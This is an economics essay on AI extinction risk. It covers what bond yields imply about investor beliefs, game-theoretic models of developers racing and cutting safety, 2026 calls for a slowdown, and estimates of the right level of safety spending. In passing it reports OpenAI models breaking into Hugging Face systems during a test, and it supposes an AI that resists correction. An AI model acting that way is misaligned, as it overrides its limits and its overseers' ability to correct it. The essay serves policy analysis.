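Extinction can still affect the price of money later compared with money now. That price is the real interest rate, meaning the rate after subtracting inflation. In January 2023 Chow, Halperin and Mazlish published an essay arguing that real rates should reveal whether investors expect AI to transform the world. Their argument starts from a formula:

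r ≈ ρ + γg + δ

This is the Ramsey formula from the discussion of discounting, with γ in place of η. It also splits the earlier δ into ρ, which is people's impatience, and a narrower δ, which is only the hazard rate (the chance each year that humanity dies out).

With ρ = 1%, γ = 1, g = 2% and no risk of extinction, r is 3%. Adding a hazard rate of 2% raises it to 5%. People who may not live to spend their savings save less, so borrowers have to offer them higher interest. Fast growth also raises r, because people who expect to be rich soon have little reason to save now. With no extinction risk, growth of 30% a year would put r at 31%.

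The essay's main model used a 2% yearly chance of transformative AI, later rising to 4%. If the technology arrived, there was a 15% chance it would cause extinction and an 85% chance growth would jump to 30%. The model predicted a 30-year real rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% without transformative AI. The actual rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. A 50% chance of transformative AI by 2032 would have added 6.5 percentage points. Chow and colleagues concluded that either such AI was probably decades away or investors were badly wrong.

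Real rates are much less useful for telling whether investors expect AI to be dangerous. The essay's predicted real rate rose only from 5.8% to 6.3% as the assumed chance that transformative AI would cause extinction went from zero to 100%. A jump in real rates could therefore mean that investors expected either enormous wealth or extinction, and anyone using it to argue for safety research would need to know which.

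The evidence for the growth term is reasonably good. Chow and colleagues used inflation-protected bonds, and forecasts from up to 89 countries, to study how real interest rates change with expected growth. On average, real rates rose by about half a point when expected growth rose by one percentage point, but changes in expected growth explained no more than 10% of the changes in rates. If γ is 0.5 rather than 1, a jump in expected growth from 2% to 30% would add 14 points to real rates instead of 28, which would still be far outside normal experience.

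No comparable test of the extinction term exists, because nobody has a reliable record of how extinction risk has changed. The best evidence comes from studies of individuals. When a new AIDS treatment reached parts of Malawi and people could expect to live longer, they saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner, but they do not show that fear of extinction affects national interest rates.

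### What happened when new models came out

If the argument is right, real rates should rise on news that AI is progressing faster than expected. Andrews and Farboodi found the opposite when they studied AI model releases from 2023 and 2024. In July 2026 they extended the study to 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025, covering Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Yields on some long-term US government bonds fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average around a release and stayed lower for weeks. Yields on inflation-protected bonds also fell.

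Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. Yields did not change significantly around the other 13. To test whether chance could explain the pattern, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates. After correcting for the number of bonds tested, they put the probability of getting such a result by chance across all 30 releases at about 4% for a window of 15 trading days on each side, and 13% for a window of 30. For the 17 releases alone, the probabilities were below 1% and 4%.

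In a simple model, a fall in yields means that investors expect slower growth or think an extreme outcome is less likely, such as extinction or a world so rich that money no longer matters. If extreme outcomes alone explained the falls, the average release would have had to cut the yearly probability investors gave to such outcomes by about 0.1 percentage points, or almost 3 points over all 30 releases. That is hard to believe, because investors would have had to start with a yearly probability of about 3% or more, when the 30-year real rate was only 1.6%.

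The ratio rule gives a more direct test. A changed chance of extinction cannot alter the price of ordinary government bonds relative to inflation-protected bonds with the same maturity, but that relative price rose. At least part of the movement must have come from something else, possibly lower expected inflation.

Economists have proposed other explanations. AI might shift wealth towards rich households, which save more of it, or leave workers worse off and more eager to hold safe assets. Kung, Lustig and Paron argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that faster growth would make government debt safer. They calculate that an extra tenth of a percentage point of productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion to the debt's value. If safer debt were the reason, insurance against a US government default should also have become cheaper, but its price hardly changed.

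Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields fell around releases of models whose weights the developer kept private, but rose around releases of models whose weights anyone could download. Investors might have expected open models to bring faster growth or greater danger, either of which would raise yields. Andrews and Farboodi also checked share prices and found little systematic movement in the S&P 500 or in shares of the chipmaker Nvidia.

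### Real yields in late 2026

In March 2026 Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations were not showing up in interest rates (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026). Real yields have since risen substantially. The ten-year real yield was 2.91% on 2 December (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026). The 30-year real yield was 3.19% on 23 November, about twice its level at the end of 2022 (the German market report *US-Anleihen*, 2026). An auction of ten-year inflation-protected bonds that month produced the highest real yield since 2002.

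Some of the rise in yields may reflect hopes for AI. A Reuters column, *Can Wall Street keep partying while bond markets burn?* (2026), described the rise as a sign that investors expected strong growth. The bank ING attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, and roughly 70% of that fifth to expected productivity and growth, according to Financial Express' *AI boom blamed for 20% of US bond yield surge*. ING did not attribute any of the rise to fear of extinction. The ordinary ten-year yield rose by 1.2 percentage points between the start of 2026 and early October. If ING's shares apply to that rise, hopes for AI-driven growth account for about 0.17 points of it.

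Many other forces were also affecting bond yields. *Analysis-AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) described AI companies and governments selling more bonds, which pushes up borrowing costs whatever investors think about the distant future. Traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates in December. The extra return that investors demand for holding ten-year bonds instead of short-term ones had reached a 12-year high in October. Ten-year real yields had been higher still in January 2000, at 4.41%, when hardly any investors were thinking about dangerous AI.

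Chow and colleagues argue that transformative AI would affect interest rates enough to outweigh every other influence on them, but this holds only if investors consider such AI fairly likely. The table shows how much different chances of extinction over the next ten years should add to the ten-year real yield, if the risk is spread evenly across those years.

| Chance of extinction within ten years | Addition to the ten-year real yield |
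| --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.1 points |
| 5% | 0.5 points |
| 10% | 1.1 points |
| 50% | 7 points |

Today's yields are hard to reconcile with a widespread belief in a 50% chance. They are compatible with a belief in a 1% chance, which would raise the ten-year yield by less than the 0.17 percentage points it fell in that October week. Yet in the earlier worked example, a 1% chance of extinction justified $13.6 billion of safety spending.

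### Could investors who fear extinction move the market?

Someone who expects real rates to rise can sell long-term bonds short. Chow and colleagues calculated that a three-percentage-point rise would cut the price of a fund holding long-term inflation-protected bonds by about 60%, and that at least $1 trillion was at stake in the US government bond market alone. They thought professional investors were unlikely to pass up so much money.

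But the bet pays only if other investors change their minds before the catastrophe. If it came without warning, the bet would never pay, as Chow and colleagues acknowledge. Even if investors do change their minds in time, the short seller may first lose money for years and be forced to close the position. One commenter on the essay pointed out that the trading firm Jane Street does not make bets on interest rates that could take several years to pay off.

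They reply that people can also borrow, which does not depend on anyone else changing their mind. A person who expects a 50% chance of extinction next year, and the same income as now if they survive, should be willing to borrow at any real rate below 100%. In practice, lenders limit how much people can borrow and charge most of them more than they charge the government. The few who are very worried might therefore have little influence on interest rates. If investors with 5% of the world's wealth expected a 5% yearly hazard and everyone else expected none, the wealth-weighted average would be 0.25%.

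Another commenter doubted that traders had assigned any probability to transformative AI. This was more plausible in early 2023 than it is now, because a company has since warned investors about existential risk when it went public. But a bond trader could read that warning without estimating the probability.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI creates new goods that people badly want, such as cures for ageing, an extra dollar might be worth as much to them after they become rich as it was before, so they would have good reason to keep saving. Growth would then do little to raise real rates. The extinction term would be unaffected, because people who expect to die would not expect to be able to buy the new goods.

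Uncertainty creates a bigger difficulty. People who are unsure how much they will be able to consume tend to save more as a precaution, which lowers rates. Chow and colleagues include this in a fuller version of the formula, which without the separate extinction term is

r = ρ + γg − ½γ²·Var

where Var is the variance of consumption growth. If γ is 1 and the standard deviation of growth is 10 percentage points, uncertainty lowers r by half a point.

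A catastrophe that people survived could lower rates further. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a disaster that halves everyone's consumption but leaves governments able to repay their debts. With γ = 1, a dollar would be worth twice as much to the survivors, so people would save more in case it happened, and r would fall by about one point. A 1% yearly chance of extinction would raise r by one point, so if investors feared both, the two effects would cancel and real rates would not change.

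## How competition between developers affects safety spending

Safety research costs a developer more than money when it has rivals. The same staff and compute could have gone into a better model, and a rival may reach the market first. Suppose each dollar of safety spending costs a developer another c dollars in expected profit because it loses ground. In the earlier model, the developer then spends

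s = k · ln(b · p0 · L / (k · (1 + c)))

or nothing if that is negative. A developer that bears 5% of a $10 trillion loss would spend $1.6 billion without rivals. If c is 1, it spends $0.9 billion. If c is 4 or more, it spends nothing.

### A game with two developers

Two developers compete for a prize of 100. They split it equally if both are careful or if both rush. If only one rushes, it gets 90 and the other gets 10. Each developer that rushes adds a 10% chance of a disaster that costs each of them 300. The table gives one developer's expected payoff.

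| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Be careful | 50 | −20 |
| Rush | 60 | −10 |

Each developer gets 10 more by rushing, whatever its rival does, so both rush and each ends up with −10 instead of the 50 it would get if neither rushed. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A developer with no rival would have no reason to rush, because it would collect the whole prize either way.

A developer that rushes gains 40 of the prize but raises its expected loss by 10% of what it would lose in a disaster. Care becomes the better choice once the loss to each developer exceeds 400. At 500, a developer's expected payoff is 50 from being careful and 40 from rushing if its rival is careful, or −40 and −50 if the rival rushes. Only the loss that developers expect to bear themselves affects this choice. If the worldwide loss were 10,000, each developer would have to bear more than 4% of it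 for care to be the better choice.

The result also depends on how the risks combine. Suppose the danger comes only from the system that wins the race, so the chance of disaster is 20% whether one developer rushes or both do. With a loss of 500, a developer gets 50 from care and −10 from rushing if its rival is careful. If its rival rushes, it gets −90 from care and −50 from rushing. Each developer now does better by matching the other, so both could end up being careful or both could end up rushing.

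*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the type of game changes with the probability of doom. It adds that restraint could become everyone's best choice if a losing developer's AI could also cause the disaster. In the first version of the game, restraint is everyone's best choice when the loss is 500.

### More rivals and more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) extended the idea to any number of teams. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, where e is enmity. When e is 1, losing the race is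 as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams do not know anyone's capability, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s·e, so the expected gain is ε·s·e/μ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous, which costs ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

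s = μ / (e · n)

or the team chooses complete safety if this is more than 1. With more rivals, a team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its own AI more dangerous.

The table uses their formulas with e = 1 and μ = 2, so differences in capability can be up to twice as large as the advantage from dropping every precaution.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
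| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Information about capabilities is dangerous because teams can use it to judge when cutting safety is worth the gamble. A team may cut safety to catch up if it knows it is weak, or to stay ahead if it knows a rival is close.

Adding rivals can reduce the risk. If teams know only their own capability, and capability matters much more than cutting corners, the winner of a larger race is less likely to be a weak team that cut corners. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to about 1.3% with five.

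*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model sets every firm's payoff in a disaster to zero, so a disaster hurts them all equally. The firms also choose their safety level only once and cannot respond to their rivals' choices.

### When a larger disaster deters nobody

In the model by Tan, the size of the disaster has no effect on the decision to race. A developer that deploys first pays a cost I and wins a market worth V with probability π. Otherwise there is a disaster that costs both developers D. If the winner takes everything, the two choices are worth

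Deploy: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Wait: −(1 − π)D

The disaster term appears in both lines and cancels out, so the developer deploys whenever πV is greater than I. Suppose I is 10, π is 80% and D is 500. The developer deploys once the market is worth more than 12.5, even though it expects to lose money if the market is worth less than 137.5. Doubling D raises the break-even value to 262.5 but leaves the deployment threshold at 12.5.

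This result depends on the assumption that if one developer waits, its rival will deploy an equally dangerous system. Tan contrasts the result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players choose before the race begins and a large enough loss makes mutual restraint stable. The two models are compatible because, in the second version of the game above, a large loss keeps both developers careful if each trusts the other, but does not change the choice of a developer that is sure its rival will rush.

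Fear of disaster can even make a developer move faster. If it thinks its own system has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's only 80%, getting there first reduces the expected loss by a tenth of D, or 50 when D is 500. Tan calls this the "saviour premium" and sees the same reasoning in public statements by Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, though they cannot all be right that their own system is the safest.

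*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models more directly how firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. The firms are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained in an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

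They also found that limiting developers' resources can backfire. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but in a market with few firms it can also make AGI safer, because each firm can spend more on both speed and safety.

### When developers can respond to each other

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI developers that can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed fraction g of the top speed of AI development. A disaster can happen only when the leading AI is ahead of that knowledge, and it permanently ends both developers' profits. A developer's profits rise at a rate α with its own progress and fall at a rate β with its rival's.

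In the simplest version, the hazard rate is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety. The outcome then depends on whether that rate is above or below two thresholds, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. Suppose g is 50%, α is 20% a year and β is 10% a year, which puts the thresholds at 5% and 10% a year:

- Below 5%, both developers would rather race than hold back together.
- Between 5% and 10%, they might race or might both keep pace with safety, depending on what each expects the other to do.
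- Above 10%, constant racing is no longer stable, because a developer would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

If safety knowledge advanced at 80% of top speed, the thresholds would fall to 2% and 4%. Public money that speeds up safety research could therefore also make restraint easier to sustain. But if AI is already far ahead of safety, the leader keeps racing because safety would take too long to catch up. The model also assumes that safety progress comes from outside at no cost to the developers, so it does not predict how much they would spend on safety themselves.

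Restraint is harder to sustain when developers can hide their best models. At a discount rate of 12% and a hazard rate of 5.5%, restraint breaks down if a developer can conceal its progress for more than about 17 months. If the hazard rate is 5.1%, three or four months of concealment is enough to break it down.

Armstrong and colleagues found that information about rivals mostly increases the danger, while Fudenberg and Koh found that it makes restraint easier. The results differ because Fudenberg and Koh assume that developers can respond when a rival speeds up, which gives each a reason not to cheat. Their assumption is more realistic, since real developers release new models every few months and can see what their rivals release. Tan suggests that monitoring would help while rivals were far from finishing, but could set off a sprint once one learned that the other was close.

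### How much of the hurry comes from rivalry

Gan (2026) tried to quantify the effect in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The model covers the period between the arrival of AI that automates machine-learning engineering and the arrival of AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A developer that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but each of N developers takes into account only 1/N of the danger that its speed adds.

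| Arrangement | Compute used for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three developers under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Three developers, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four developers racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

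If developers set a common rule to maximise their joint payoff, ignoring losses to everyone else, they would still choose to go far more slowly than they do when each decides separately.

Gan measures the pressure to hurry by how much danger a month's delay must remove for a developer to accept the delay. Under the common rule, the month must reduce the cumulative hazard (the monthly hazard rates added together) by 0.25 percentage points to make up for receiving the profits later. When three developers race, each counts only a third of the danger, so the required reduction triples to 0.75 points. The chance of winning the prize adds another 7.5 points, for a total of about 8.3.

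Removing the prize for speed would close 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. But if developers first had to count all the danger from their own research, removing the prize would close only 39% of the original gap. The average of the two figures is 65%, but it would be 44% if the catastrophe risk at full speed were 25% instead of 75%.

These percentages do not measure real competition. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the strength of rivalry in the model so that three racing developers would put half their compute into capability research. The model therefore shows how strong rivalry would have to be for developers to race that hard while knowing the danger was that great. Executives who doubted the danger might race just as hard under much less pressure from rivals.

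The model also holds safety research at 5% of compute. Raising every developer's share to 25% would cut the risk to 54%, but developers would use some of the extra safety to race faster.

One developer could still greatly reduce the risk by acting alone. If it slowed to the pace of the common rule, its two rivals would cut capability research from 50% of compute to 35%, and the risk would fall from 75% to 57%. That 18-percentage-point reduction is 27% of what the common rule would achieve.

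Gan finds that developers would also slow down if they all published their capability findings immediately, because nobody could get ahead. In practice, publication takes time, companies keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read the results too.

### The 2026 calls for a slowdown

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development. They said every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", as Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* reports.

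On 12 September Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower progress in capabilities. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest developers had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Yet none had named a future model it would delay, according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*. Earlier that month, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra. These releases show developers pushing ahead while their leaders worried about the pace, though they broke no promise because they came before the essay.

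The race models predict that developers would call for common rules, because a developer that loses by slowing down alone may sincerely want a rule that binds everyone. But a large company might also want rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet. Vice President JD Vance said the requests for regulation came across as "a bit of a Trojan horse". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. A developer risks little by asking for a common rule while none exists, so the calls alone are weak evidence of what developers would accept.

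Actions that involve a commercial sacrifice are better evidence, and developers have taken some. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI also put off going public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). These actions show that developers have some room to act alone despite competition. But GPT-6.1 Astra's flaws would have bothered customers too, so holding it back is weak evidence that OpenAI would do the same for dangers customers would not notice.

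Anthropic and OpenAI also promised independent evaluators the same sort of access that employees have. Fudenberg and Koh argue that such evaluators could make restraint easier by revealing progress before a model's release. Musk said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. If companies did that without outside evaluators, rivals would know less about one another's progress and have more reason to race.

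Developers may also face antitrust suits if they slow down together. ABC15's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports a suit claiming that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers. OpenAI's Sam Altman has said the company does not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before addressing safety.

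On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and outside audits. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and does not limit how fast they develop AI. Gan thinks it could lower the risk by improving safety work but would not slow the race between developers.

### When competition rewards safety

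In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says Anthropic has tried to get AI companies to compete on safety. In the two-developer game, this could work even if customers did not prefer the careful developer. With the original loss of 300, a developer gains from rushing only if rushing alone gets it more than 80 of the prize. If enough customers avoided the rushing developer to reduce its share from 90 to 75, both developers would do better to be careful.

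In the spending model, a reward for safety makes c negative. If each dollar of safety spending earned back 50 cents in extra profit, the developer that bears 5% of the loss would spend $2.3 billion instead of $1.6 billion. It would need to earn back 95 cents per dollar to spend the socially optimal $4.6 billion.

Competition gives airlines a reason to invest in safety because their passengers are the people most at risk, hear about crashes, and can book with another airline next time. Nick Reese, a former US homeland security official, told the Los Angeles Times that AI companies could define success as airlines do, by running on time and not crashing. But most victims of an AI catastrophe would not be the developer's customers, and they might not survive to choose a competitor.

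Customers' demand for reliability could still lead developers to fund some useful research. In 2026, OpenAI models broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face during an internal test. Customers who saw the news had a reason to ask whether an AI agent would stay within its limits, and a developer could win their business by showing convincingly that its agents would. Some of the research needed to show this might also help prevent a catastrophe. The commercial reward would be much smaller if the first developer to reach a powerful system gained a lasting lead, because customers would have no comparable developer to switch to.

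Amodei still wants developers to compete on safety, but he no longer thinks investing in risk prevention is enough. He now says capabilities must advance more slowly so safety work can keep up.

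## Estimates of how much society should spend

A government that wanted to make up for developers' weak incentives would need a target for safety spending. Published estimates of the right amount range from nothing to nearly everything people consume. They are based on different assumptions about how dangerous AI is, but much of the spread comes from assumptions about how well spending reduces the danger.

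### What a small reduction in risk is worth

US agencies use the value of a statistical life to judge safety measures. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying this year by one in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent an average of one death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. Economists estimate the figure by asking people what they would pay for safety, by looking at what they spend on things like smoke alarms, or by measuring how much extra employers pay for dangerous work. Officials adjust it as prices and incomes change, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis*.

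At $10 million per life, cutting the risk of death by 0.1 percentage points for 340 million Americans is worth $3.4 trillion. This figure excludes future generations and people in other countries.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, make a more cautious calculation of the same kind. They consider a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that would cost the US government less than $400 billion over ten years. AI safety and governance would get at most $10 billion of this, and most of the rest would go on pandemics. They judge that the package would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. They then value that reduction in three steps:

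- Such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points. That saves 181,500 American lives on average.
- At $7 million per life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the benefit arrives only after ten years and the government discounts it at 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

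The package therefore passes the test. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 points is more likely. With that figure, the department's main value of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

They do not estimate the effect of the AI spending alone. On their cautious assumptions, $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by about one in 65,000.

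Shulman and Thornley deliberately leave out future generations. If preventing those generations from existing counted as an overwhelming loss, governments should demand extreme sacrifices from people today for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would not accept. Under their approach, using the cautious figures, a $1 trillion programme that cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost.

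The value of a statistical life is open to dispute. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026) withdrew its guidance on the figure in February, partly because the guidance could appear to inflate benefits, and returned to a method in line with other agencies'. Health economists often use a lower standard of $50,000 for each year of healthy life saved. By that standard, a 0.1-point cut is worth only about $206 billion, too little to justify the package, although a 0.5-point cut would still be enough.

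Governments also spend far less on a comparable danger than these values imply. In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) put the cost of American asteroid defence at a generous $3 billion and guessed that it had halved the risk, which works out at about $0.75 million per American life. Voters may care less about extinction than about the same number of separate deaths, or may find such small probabilities hard to judge. Countries can also rely on one another's spending, since deflecting an asteroid protects everyone. The last two explanations would account for governments spending too little, but would not show that the lives are worth less.

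### Jones and the comparison with Covid-19

Jones starts from the Covid pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP, mostly by limiting their economic activity, in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. A 1% risk from AI is about three times as large. He accepts that the pandemic was short and that 4% was not necessarily the right amount. Lashkari's *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* adds that the costs of fighting Covid were well defined, while it is less clear what money spent on AI risk would achieve.

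In Jones's model, people choose how much of their income to spend on reducing the risk before it either strikes or passes. The best amount satisfies

u′(c) = −δ′(x) · β · V

The left side is the welfare lost by consuming one dollar less. On the right, −δ′(x) is how much the last dollar of spending x lowers the chance of extinction, V is the welfare people expect from the rest of their lives, and β discounts it because it lies in the future. The condition can also be written as

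s / (1 − s) = η · δ · v

where s is the share of income spent on safety, δ is the remaining risk, and v is the value of a person's future life divided by their yearly consumption. The elasticity η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With a cautious η of 0.01, a risk of 1% and a v of 180 ($10 million divided by about $56,000), the right side is 1.8%.

The full calculation gives much larger spending estimates. Its baseline assumes a 1% risk ten years away. Spending could remove up to half of that risk, and a year's GDP would remove a quarter of the total.

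| Change from the baseline | Best spending per year, as a share of GDP |
| --- | --- |
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| Danger is 20 years away | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

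Jones also ran ten million simulations with randomly drawn inputs, including a risk anywhere between zero and 2%. The optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. It was zero in 33% of them, because the risk was small, spending was ineffective, or both. With the other inputs at their baseline values, optimal spending is zero if the risk is 0.1%, or if the risk is 1% but spending could remove only a tenth of it.

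These percentages look too high for the inputs. Jones values removing all of the removable risk at about 60% of one year's GDP, but spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years would total 158% of one year's GDP and remove only two-thirds of that risk. The cause appears to be mismatched units, because the model measures the value of life in years of consumption but counts ten years of spending as one.

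The simple model from the start supports the same caution. With Jones's k of about $42 trillion, spending is worthwhile only if the expected loss it could remove is larger than that. If spending could remove half of a 1% risk to 340 million lives, valued at $10 million each, it would remove an expected loss of $17 trillion, which is too little to make it worthwhile.

If the model included the cost of spending in all ten years, optimal spending in the baseline case would be zero. In Jones's equation, making spending ten times as expensive has the same effect as making the risk ten times smaller, so his figures still apply to risks ten times larger. Optimal spending would be 8.3% of GDP a year for a 5% risk and 15.8% for a 10% risk, and spending would be worthwhile only above a risk of about 2.4%. Someone who puts the risk at 1% would have to count future generations to justify any spending.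 Counting one future generation, as Jones does in the last row of the table, would raise optimal spending to about 5% of GDP.

The case for heavy spending therefore depends on the higher estimates of the danger, such as the medians of 5% and 10% in the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites. Lashkari quotes two critics of that survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objects that many of its questions are written from the perspective of people who already fear extinction. The author Nirit Weiss-Blatt calls it part of a "well-funded panic campaign". Jones told Gilson (2026) that he could not say exactly what the right number was.

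### Paying to remove all of the risk

Growiec and Prettner ask what share of their annual consumption people would permanently give up to be certain that AI will not wipe them out. They conclude that even very small risks justify at least 10%. Their example combines a 1% chance that AI causes extinction as soon as it takes over society's main decisions with a 1% chance that it does so 50 years later because it resists correction. In this example, people would give up between 12% and 98% of consumption, depending on the discount rate and how fast AI makes the economy grow. With a discount rate of 3% and growth of 30% a year, they would give up 25%.

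For the immediate risk alone, their model reduces to a short formula:

share = 1 − exp(−p · (ln C₀ + g/ρ))

Here p is the risk, g is the growth rate, ρ is the discount rate, and C₀ is today's consumption divided by the level at which life is no better than death. Their results imply a C₀ of about 47,000, which means that a person who now consumes $47,000 a year would find life worth living until their consumption fell to one dollar a year. The table shows how much each assumption matters when p is 1%.

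| Assumptions | Share of consumption given up each year |
| --- | --- |
| Growth of 30%, discount rate of 3%, minimum of $1 a year | 18.7% |
| The same, but no growth | 10.2% |
| The same as the first row, but a minimum of $1,000 a year | 12.9% |
| No growth and a minimum of $1,000 a year | 3.8% |
| The same as the first row, but the money removes only half the risk | 9.9% |

Growth matters because extinction would also destroy the enormous wealth that safe AI is supposed to bring. The low minimum also matters, since it makes each year of life worth nearly 11 times what a person consumes in that year, even without growth, compared with about four and a half times using Jones's figures.

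They also assume that the money removes the whole risk, so their estimate is the most that complete safety would be worth. A budget would have to account for what research can achieve.

Their results are even more sensitive to risk aversion (θ). When θ is 1, welfare rises without limit as people get richer, and a government would accept a 45% chance of immediate extinction in return for 30% growth. When θ is 1.5, welfare has an upper limit. With a C₀ of 47,000, people today already enjoy more than 99% of that limit, so growth can add almost nothing and the government would accept only a 0.28% chance of extinction.

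Growiec and Prettner think the higher value is more realistic, but use 1 to calculate what people would pay, because at higher values people would either reject the technology or give up almost everything. Economists usually estimate θ from individuals' choices about work, saving and ordinary risks. Growiec and Prettner warn that nobody knows whether θ also describes how willing humanity is to risk extinction.

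### How to divide a developer's compute

A developer could also increase safety research by moving compute it already has. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a single developer that gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. As in Gan's model of racing developers, AI goes from automating coding to surpassing top human experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A regulator minimizes this risk under two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5% of the services they would have received in those 18 months, or about two months' worth, and no new capability may arrive more than a year late.

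If customers give up compute at a steady rate, safety research can have 14.8% of compute and the risk falls to 58%. The risk falls further, to 51%, if safety research gets more than a third of all compute at the start and its share then shrinks back to 5%. This works better because early research helps reduce all later risk, and customers lose less early on, when the developer has less compute and weaker models. If the initial risk is 25%, the same approach lowers it to 14%.

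Whether capability research should also give up compute depends on what happens after the 18 months. Slowing it down delays both better models and the date when its compute becomes available for other uses. If customers could use all of that compute immediately, they would lose a lot from the delay, so the extra safety compute should come from their share. If they could not use it, capability research should give up some too. With a steady division, capability research would then fall to 41% of compute, safety research would get 14%, and the risk would be 55%.

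The answer also changes if capability research starts with more than about 64% of compute, because slowing it slightly then causes little delay. Anthropic may be in this position. Its accounts for the first half of 2026 show that at least 73% of its compute spending went on something other than paying customers. But that figure includes free users and internal use, so the research share could still be below 64%.

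Each additional sacrifice by customers reduces the risk by less. If they gave up three times as much, the risk would fall from 51% to 36%, and doubling that sacrifice would only lower it to 30%. Slowing development can reduce the risk far more. In Gan's racing model, a common rule that stretched the same period to 69 months left a risk of 6%.

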